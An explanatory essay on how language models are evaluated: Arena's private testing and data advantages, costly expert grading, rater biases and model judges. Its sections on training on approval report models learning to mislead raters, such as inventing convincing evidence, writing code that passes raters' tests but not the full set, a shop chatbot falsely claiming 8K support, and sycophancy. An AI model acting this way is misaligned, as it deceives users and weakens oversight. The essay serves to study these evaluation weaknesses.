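Their main finding is that Arena let some developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers found 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the image leaderboard, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. They identified the models largely by asking each one who had made it, so the counts are approximate.

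Choosing the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because the winner was probably lucky. A rating based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical models would on average score about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place on the current leaderboard.

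Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so a difference of this size can easily arise by chance, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

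New votes after release would expose a lucky score, but they would not remove the advantage of a version that Arena's voters really do prefer. Whether other users would also prefer it depends on how much they resemble those voters.

The study's second complaint is that developers whose models appear more often get more data, because they see more of the prompts that visitors write. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

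The researchers tested how much such data helps by training three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
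| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but didn't improve the score on the general test. The researchers take this as a sign that developers can fit their models to Arena without making them better overall. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o rather than a person, and the general test's multiple-choice questions don't measure the conversational skills that the training might have improved. Still, a developer with access to Arena's prompts seems likely to do better on Arena.

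The third complaint is that Arena had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. This affected a slightly larger share of open models (88% to 89%) than of proprietary ones (80%). Retirement can distort the ratings of the models that remain, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that old and new votes measure the same thing. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the researchers retired one model halfway through, just as the mix of tasks changed. The final ranking differed from the one produced when all four models stayed in.

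### What Arena changed, and what it still allows

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's rules in late 2026 meet some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Developers receive private scores and may withdraw a model. They cannot stop a test of a public model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several versions allowed, with no published number |
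| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such requirement |
| Show models according to how uncertain their ratings are | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list of models retired from comparisons |

Other changes respond more directly to Llama 4. A developer that gives the public early access to a model through Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Until at least April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also let a developer choose the standing instructions its public model received during testing. The later rules omit that option.

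Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes dilute the luck involved in picking the best of many versions, though discarding the old votes would remove it entirely. Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to very frequent comparisons when calculating ratings, so a model no longer gains influence over the ratings just by appearing more often. Its developer still sees the extra prompts from those appearances.

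Arena defends private testing by arguing that companies try many versions before a release anyway, and that testing on Arena gives the public a say in which one they choose. That is a good reason to allow the tests, but not to keep the scores secret. A company could publish how many versions it tested and all their ratings without revealing how it built them.

Arena also has a financial interest in keeping developers happy, because it sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. This service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), up from $1.7 billion in January. This doesn't show that Arena favours its customers, who would get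 little value from a leaderboard that people stopped trusting.

Outsiders can partly check Arena's rankings because Arena has published its ranking code, a share of its votes, and the full history of its leaderboards. But Singh and colleagues found that the public data left out the private comparisons, so outsiders could not count how many versions a developer had tried before it published a score.

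## Expert grading and what it costs

Arena visitors can say which note would suit a neighbour, but few could judge a memo on whether a German supermarket chain should expand into Italy. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) at Sovrano AI interviewed and selected 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management to judge such memos. The experts wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers, then graded six frontier models' answers.

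### How the experts graded

Each task came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. In the supermarket task, the chief executive can open 300 stores in northern Italy, form a joint venture with an Italian chain, or invest mainly in Germany and run a small Italian trial. The model has to write a one-page memo recommending one option. The checklist has eight items, including reasons for rejecting the other options and a breakdown of capital spending for each of the five years.

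The graders saw the six answers in random order, without the models' names, and judged them in three ways:

- **Rubric:** a score from 1 to 5 for each of knowledge of the field, fit to the local market, reasoning, communication and practicality.
- **Checklist:** a hit, a miss or a partial hit, which counts as half, for each entry.
- **Ranking:** all six answers in order of preference.

Two experts independently graded every answer. Each took about five hours to grade the six answers to one task, or about 50 minutes per answer. With two experts per task, grading all 413 tasks would take about 4,130 hours, consistent with the paper's total of more than 4,000.

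The researchers counted a task as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 on the rubric and met at least 60% of the checklist. For 33 of the tasks, the task's writer also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it without knowing that a person had written it.

| Source of the answer | Solved (413 tasks) | Ranked first (413 tasks) | Solved (33 tasks) | Ranked first (33 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
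| Human expert | – | – | 92.4% | 74.2% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 56.9% | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 51.3% | 22.5% | 33.3% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 34.1% | 9.4% | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 26.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 21.1% | 5.0% | 12.1% | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | 18.4% | 5.7% | 13.6% | 1.5% |

### Is the gap between experts and models real?

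Arnal and colleagues compare the experts' 92.4% with Fable 5's 56.9%, but those figures come from different sets of tasks. On the 33 tasks that both attempted, Fable 5 solved 39.4%, so the gap is wider than in the headline comparison. But there are two reasons to think this wider gap overstates the experts' advantage.

Before accepting a task, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, attempt it, and a Google model marked the answers against the checklist. If Haiku met more than 60% of the checklist on average, the expert had to rewrite the task, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per task. The filter removed tasks that models find easy, so Fable 5's 56.9% doesn't estimate how much executive work it can do. The filter may also have favored tasks that are unusually hard for Anthropic's models. On the 100 tasks where Haiku did worst, Fable 5 dropped to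 second place, though that could be chance.

The experts who wrote the ideal answers had also written the checklist, so they knew what was on it. The supermarket task, for example, doesn't ask for capital spending year by year, but its checklist requires it. The researchers even rejected tasks that revealed checklist items. It is therefore unsurprising that the experts' answers met 94.9% of the checklist on the 33 shared tasks, while Fable 5's met 54.8%. The gap on the rubric was much smaller, with the experts scoring 4.33 and Fable 5 scoring 4.04.

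The best evidence for the experts is that graders ranked their answers first 74% of the time. But the same graders also marked the checklist, which may have influenced their preferences. A fairer test would have experts answer tasks they hadn't written, without seeing the checklist.

### How far two experts agree

Two graders' rubric scores for the same answer to the supermarket task averaged 4.2 and 1.8. Their checklist scores were nearly the same, at 2 and 1.5 out of 8.

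The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two experts ranking the same six answers had an average tau of 0.34, which means they agreed on about 10 of the 15 pairs, when guessing would give 7 or 8. Each expert was more consistent with themselves, with a tau of 0.77 between their ranking and their rubric scores. Experts agreed with one another most on the checklist (0.43), probably because its questions are narrower.

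Two experts' rubric scores had a correlation of 0.29. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of the two scores has a reliability of 0.45, so even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with that average at only 0.67. For the checklist, the correlation between experts was 0.52, and a perfect judge's expected correlation with their average is 0.83.

One expert's grade for one answer is therefore weak evidence, but much of the noise averages out over hundreds of tasks. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their data, 150 tasks were usually enough to separate each model from the next. The ten most lenient graders ranked the models in the same order as the full group, and so did the ten strictest, except that their grades did not separate the top two.

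### A model judge on the same answers

Arnal and colleagues then had the model DeepSeek v4-Pro grade every answer with the same three methods. Its rankings had an average tau of 0.47 with an individual expert's, compared with 0.34 between two experts. The researchers argue that the higher correlation is an artefact of DeepSeek's more spread-out scores. Its average rubric scores ran from 2.72 for the worst model to 4.54 for the best, while the experts' ran from 3.04 to 4.14. They call it "wrong-headed" to conclude that DeepSeek represents the average expert better than another expert does.

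The judge exaggerated the gaps between models, but that can't explain the higher tau. Tau depends only on the order of the answers, which exaggerating the gaps doesn't change.

A model judge that agrees with experts more than they agree with one another may still be poor at assessing individual answers. A judge could ignore the answers and always rank Fable 5 first, GPT-5.5 second and so on down to Mistral Large. Based on the experts' average ranks for the six models, this fixed list would have a tau of roughly 0.4 with a typical expert. (This assumes that one model's chance of beating another rises in proportion to the gap between their average ranks.) The list would agree with that expert more closely than a second expert would, because the second expert also makes errors.

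The judge nevertheless ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, on both the rubric and the checklist, whereas BLEU put Opus 4.8 first. Arnal and colleagues conclude that human evaluation is "still unmatched" by any automatic measurement, but the judge would have been enough for ranking these six models.

The experts' grades were still needed to confirm the judge's ranking, and one judge's success with six fairly well-separated models may not extend to closer ones. The judge's scores for each model were also less accurate than its ranking. It graded GPT-5.5 as meeting 51% of the checklist, compared with the experts' 58%. That gap matters to a company deciding whether a model is good enough to use, even if the ranking is correct.

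### The price of a small difference

The sample-size formula gives the number of comparisons needed to tell two models apart. An expert who spends 50 minutes on each answer needs 100 minutes to compare two.

Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and grade models, lists an average rate of $86 an hour on its website, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026). It pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. A client therefore pays roughly $129 for each hour of an expert's time.

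| Better model's win rate | Comparisons needed | Hours at 3 minutes each | Hours at 100 minutes each | Client's bill for the expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 10 | 330 | $42,000 |
| 55% | 780 | 39 | 1,300 | $170,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 245 | 8,200 | $1.05 million |

Detecting a 52% win rate would take one expert about four years of full-time work. This estimate covers only grading and assumes that one expert judges each comparison. Scoring answers can require fewer judgements than choosing the better of two, because scores record how much better one answer is. EuroExec's 150 tasks would take two experts 1,500 hours and would distinguish six models, though the differences between those models were fairly large.

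Detecting small differences between models also requires more tasks. Asking more experts to grade the same answers reduces rater error, but doesn't show how the models would do on other tasks. With two experts per task, 4,900 comparisons would require 2,450 tasks, about six times as many as EuroExec has, and someone would have to write the additional ones.

### Why the bill grows as models improve

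Better models are given longer and more complicated tasks, and their work takes longer to check. Arnal and colleagues give the average response length as about 7,500 words. If that is the length of a single answer, each expert had to read and grade six answers totaling 45,000 words in five hours. The answer printed in the paper has only about 500 words, so the average may refer to all six answers together. Some tasks now call for whole spreadsheets instead of text. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), language models and people built financial models, such as forecasts for a merger, for 25 tasks, but people graded the results of only 10.

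As the leading models get closer in quality, telling them apart takes more comparisons. Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of comparisons needed. If the answers also take twice as long to read, grading costs eight times as much.

Fewer people can judge the work, too. For *FrontierFinance*, a finance expert graded the spreadsheets built by people, while annotators supervised by an analyst graded those built by AI. The annotators had finance degrees and two to three years' experience with financial data, but their expertise was mainly in making templates, and the tasks required building a financial model from scratch. Any difference in scores between people and AI could partly reflect this difference in graders.

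Finally, the grades apply only to the answers the experts read. Adding one new model to EuroExec would take two experts about 690 hours, or $89,000 at the same rate. The developers would also need some old answers regraded, in case the new graders were stricter. Arnal and colleagues expect adding models to become harder as they lose access to the original experts. The grades also go out of date quickly. The study tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by November 2026 Gemini 4 was leading Arena's text leaderboard.

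Experts can write a checklist once and have it reused to grade new responses. For *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of how well models understand spreadsheets, professionals wrote tasks with yes-or-no criteria, and a model judge applies those criteria to each new response. The experts' work is then mostly done up front, provided the judge applies the criteria correctly. But the professionals started from work that frontier models had failed to do for them, so someone will have to find harder tasks as models learn to do that work.

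### What experts earn, and how many there are

Pay for experts varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to physicists and $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports even higher top rates. But for American work in law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median advertised rates on 4 December 2026 ranging from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another. The 1,300 hours needed to detect a 55% win rate would cost about $31,000 in wages at the lower rate and $390,000 at the higher one. Arnal and colleagues paid their experts a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries in their countries.

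Companies can hire enough professionals for a study of EuroExec's size. Angelo reports that Mercor took on 30,000 contractors in 2025 and says it pays experts about $2 million a day. At $86 an hour, that pays for about 23,000 hours of work a day, more than five times what all of EuroExec's grading would take. Finding the few people who know a narrow field well enough is harder.

Large AI companies can also afford the bill. Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to 茄子. It has since raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, double its valuation in late 2025 (TrustList, *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*). Much of Mercor's revenue pays for training data rather than evaluation, so it doesn't measure what companies spend on grading. Still, the cost seems more likely to stop academics and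 small firms from checking frontier models than to stop the developers.

Cheaper raters don't always save money. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled whether "they" referred to one person or several. The crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 people, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75. They were also right more often than crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English (80.8% against 68.5%), although the student group was too small to rule out chance.

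### Raters who pass the work to chatbots

Evaluators who pay for human judgement may get a chatbot's output instead. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that others had missed it. Nine of the survey's respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites two earlier studies. One estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers used models to write text, and in the other, 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted to using them for open-ended questions.

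Experts also use AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for doing so. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). The firings don't show how common the practice is, because they include only people who were caught.

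Time pressure is one cause. The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed more than 30 workers for an investigation published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026). One was a retail specialist whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. Her employer cut the time allowed for each task from 8 hours to 5, then to 3.5. She turned off the software that monitored her computer, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request too hard for them, and had another chatbot check whether the result sounded human. Another worker turned off the timer and finished his tasks unpaid. If many workers do this, companies' recorded hours understate how long expert work takes.

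Most of this evidence concerns written text, where researchers can look for a chatbot's style. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection isn't yet possible even in text. A score of 4 out of 5 has no style, so someone checking ratings has to rely on other clues, such as how quickly the rater finished.

If raters copy their grades from a chatbot, their labels are less useful for checking model judges, because a judge whose grades match theirs may only be matching another model. The raters would probably also agree with one another more, which would make their labels look more reliable. The low agreement between EuroExec's experts is therefore mildly reassuring, since they would probably have differed less if they had all consulted the same chatbot.

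## Where human raters judge wrongly

Even raters who do their own work can reward the wrong answer, because people often prefer a pleasing or convincing answer to a correct one. This is the strongest objection to treating human judgement as a gold standard. A developer who trains a model on raters' approval may teach it to exploit this preference.

### Confident answers

Suppose someone asks a model whether a neighbour has to keep her dog quiet at night. One answer states flatly that the law bans barking after 10 p.m. Another explains that rules vary and suggests asking the council. A rater who doesn't look up the local rules may well prefer the first answer because it sounds more expert.

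*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers. They also marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Overall quality scores correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since a good answer may deserve to sound confident, but the missed errors suggest one.

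Asking about each quality separately doesn't fully solve the problem. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can still be accurate. They had probably formed a low opinion of the whole answer and let it affect their rating of its factuality.

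The models in that study are old, but newer ones also produce convincing mistakes. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about digital circuits. On seven of the questions, students marked an incorrect answer as correct in 68% of their judgements. The researchers blame plausible explanations, but they didn't test the same answers without explanations, so the students may not have known enough about circuits.

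### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Later experiments mostly found the same thing. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was most useful.

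Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary model with three versions of it, one told to put accuracy first and two told to flatter to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. Yet people found the accurate version less satisfying and less respectful than any of the others. It would be a mistake to treat their satisfaction as a measure of accuracy, but the ratings themselves aren't necessarily wrong. An assistant that argues back may be less pleasant, and some participants were discussing matters such as a four-day working week, where no answer is simply correct.

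There are limits to the effect. The flattering versions scored no better with users than the ordinary model did, and *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that ratings rose with mild validation but fell once the flattery became obvious. (This didn't stop OpenAI from releasing a 2025 update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew as too flattering.)

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) question whether raters generally prefer answers that agree with the user. They had a model grade how much each answer in three large human preference datasets agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more and subtracted the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

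| Source of the preferences | All comparisons | User's factual claim was valid | User's moral claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The crowdworkers' choices fit this conclusion, but Arena's voters preferred agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral question. This may be because many of those voters were judging replies to their own claims. But the comparisons don't isolate agreement, because the answer that agreed more may also have been better in other ways.

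### Training on approval

These biases do more damage when developers train models on human preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the model to produce outputs that the program scores highly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects raters' judgments. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Raters had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

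| Task and training signal | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, preferences from Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent. The programs became harder to read and often passed every test the rater thought of. One wrong program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater spotted its error more easily.

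The programming result is less direct than the others because no human preferences went into the training. The researchers rewarded programs for passing two easy tests because they had noticed that raters rely on such tests. Models they trained on actual correctness improved at the tasks and misled raters far less, so the flawed signal, rather than training in general, seems to have made the other models misleading.

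*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports the same pattern in shopping advice. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction score, but empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements became more common.

A difference in persuasiveness can put the worse model on top. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers from two models. Model A is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 41% of its wrong answers. Model B is right 55% of the time, but raters approve 65% of its wrong answers. The approval rates are then

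A: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.41 = 70.4%
B: 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.65 = 78.8%

Model B wins by about 8 points although it is less accurate, and hiring more raters would only make that result look more certain. If the models were right 95% and 90% of the time, they would tie at about 88%, because raters would see fewer wrong answers. On a fixed set of questions, this problem should therefore shrink as models improve, as long as their remaining errors are no harder to spot. But evaluators keep moving to harder questions, and training on approval tends to remove the errors that raters notice first.

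### What the persuasion experiments imply

A model can be persuasive without being trained on raters' approval. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a written conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, which asked for real donations to charity, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

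The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

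Unlike raters checking an answer, these listeners were giving a political opinion. The models were also told to persuade, and most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can persuade a careful rater to approve a mistake. They do suggest that an answer containing many claims will convince people whether or not the claims are true, at least if nobody looks them up. Evaluators could cap the length of answers, but then they would no longer be judging what users receive.

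*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a rater's situation because its questions, on science, logic and probability, had right answers. Participants discussed several of them with an assistant. An assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that always argued for the right answer did so 38% of the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the first figure fell to 21% and the second rose to 67%. Raters seldom get such feedback, because an evaluator who already had the answers would have little need for raters.

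### Errors that raters could have found

The remedy for a mistaken judgement depends on whether the rater could have found the error. The reading passages in Wen and colleagues' study had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Reading one takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, and the raters had 3 minutes. Groups of people working without a time limit produced the correct answers. The study shows that hurried raters miss errors that people can find. This is a problem for anyone who relies on quick votes, but it doesn't prove that people can't judge.

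In other cases the rater lacks the information needed to catch an error. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop where a chatbot could see each product's details but the customer could not. When a customer asked for a television with 8K resolution, the model trained on immediate approval said that two of the three options had it, though none did. Nothing in the conversation reveals that this is false, so even a careful rater could approve the reply. A product list would expose this error, but there is no such easy fix for a mistake that no available expert knows enough to catch. Researchers can hardly count those mistakes either, because identifying them requires knowing the right answer.

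Experts overlook some errors that they recognise once someone points them out. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checker, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints from OpenAI. The company's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held.

### More time, more raters and reasons

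Giving hurried raters more time doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting lies and unsafe plans. Groups that took much longer were not consistently more accurate.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time but cost over five times as much. With practice, individuals reached 82.7%, but their average time per sentence also rose from about 2.4 minutes to 4.6 (the second figure includes raters who had AI help), so part of the improvement may come from the extra time. A model that searched the web was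 right 87.7% of the time.

Asking raters to justify their choices does not reliably expose bad judgements either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between two AI responses and then explain the choice. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and their explanations were as long as usual. One praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Some people may have noticed a swap without reporting it, but their explanations would still mislead an evaluator.

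### Help from another model

AI can also help a rater by finding evidence, suggesting answers or giving a verdict, but the rater may copy its mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help on the 280 sentences where their model was least confident. Shi and colleagues gave raters either three possible answers or a task split into parts, most of which the model had already filled in.

| Help given | Change in accuracy where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
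|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8 points | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | About +15 points | Significantly worse |
| Three possible answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7 points | −16 points |
| Task split into parts (Shi and colleagues) | +12 points | −14 points |

Only evidence without a verdict helped raters when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. The losses in the last column matter most, because a rater who agrees with a wrong model adds nothing. On 12.7% of all items, Shi and colleagues' unaided raters were right and the model was wrong, so people had knowledge that the model lacked. None of the methods tested for choosing between the raters' judgments and the model's consistently captured that advantage.

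Jain and colleagues raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 91.3% by giving raters only the sentences on which the model was unsure, together with the evidence. But the evidence stopped helping once the raters had more practice, and showing them the model's full reasoning with a verdict and confidence score made them worse. Evaluators would have to keep retesting whether the help works as raters and models change. The model also selects the sentences and accompanying quotations that raters see, so its confident errors never reach them.

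Another idea is to have two models argue for opposite answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single model arguing for one answer didn't help. Part of the gain may reflect an unusually low start, since guessing between the two answers would give 50% and the group that heard only one model started at 51%. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%, again at a higher cost. A one-round debate gave no benefit in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

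Critiques, in which a model points out possible errors for a person to check, suit errors that experts can recognise but tend to overlook. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 problems that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers. That percentage does not measure how many errors the checker missed, and checkers do miss serious ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a proof that passed three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it.

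Experts also have to spend time on each warning, including the false ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, which proposes errors in one step and checks them in another, so that fewer bad proofs reach the experts and few good ones get lost. The experts then depend on the checker to select what they review, which may become riskier as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which four kinds of AI oversight, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

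### Judging by results

The customer who wanted an 8K television would discover the lie when the television arrived. Liang and colleagues therefore had evaluators give ratings after learning how the purchase turned out. The researchers scored the customer's real benefit as −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with 1 for the lowest price. When evaluators rated immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero, but when they rated after learning the outcome, both rose.

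This comes close to the real-world measurement that Reiter recommends, but a language model generated all the customers, purchases and ratings used in training. When the researchers tested the finished models, people were more satisfied and made better purchases with the one trained on outcomes. Training on real outcomes would mean waiting for real customers to buy televisions that didn't suit them. For medical or legal advice, the wait could be years and the mistakes far more serious.

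## How a language model is used as a judge, and where that is good enough

Real outcomes can take months to observe, and few developers can pay experts to grade every new version of a model. Many evaluators therefore use another language model as the grader, which costs far less. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) spent about $541 on some 17,800 judged conversations, or about 3 cents each.

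### From prompt to score

A model judge is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt that asks it to evaluate text. For the two notes to Ruth, the prompt might read:

> Below are a user's request and two notes written in response. Decide which note serves the user better. Consider whether each note mentions the barking, asks for a definite change and stays friendly. Don't favour a note because it is longer or comes first. Explain your choice in two sentences, then write A, B or TIE on the last line.

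The request and the notes follow. The judge might return:

> Both notes mention the barking, but B reads like an order and could sour a friendship the user wants to keep. A is vague about what should change, though it opens a conversation.
>
> A

A short program reads the last line and records a win for Note A. It usually sends the notes again in reverse order, because order can affect the verdict. After hundreds of prompts, the evaluator averages the results into a win rate for each model.

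The judge can also score one answer at a time, or grade it against a correct answer that the evaluator supplies. With a rubric, it checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the program adds up the points.

The last step is to check the judge. People label a sample of the same items, and the evaluator compares the rate at which the judge agrees with a person to the rate at which two people agree. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites a finding by Yang and colleagues (2026) that fewer than 8% of text-generation studies with a model judge explicitly validated it against people.

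### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early check of language models as judges. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers.

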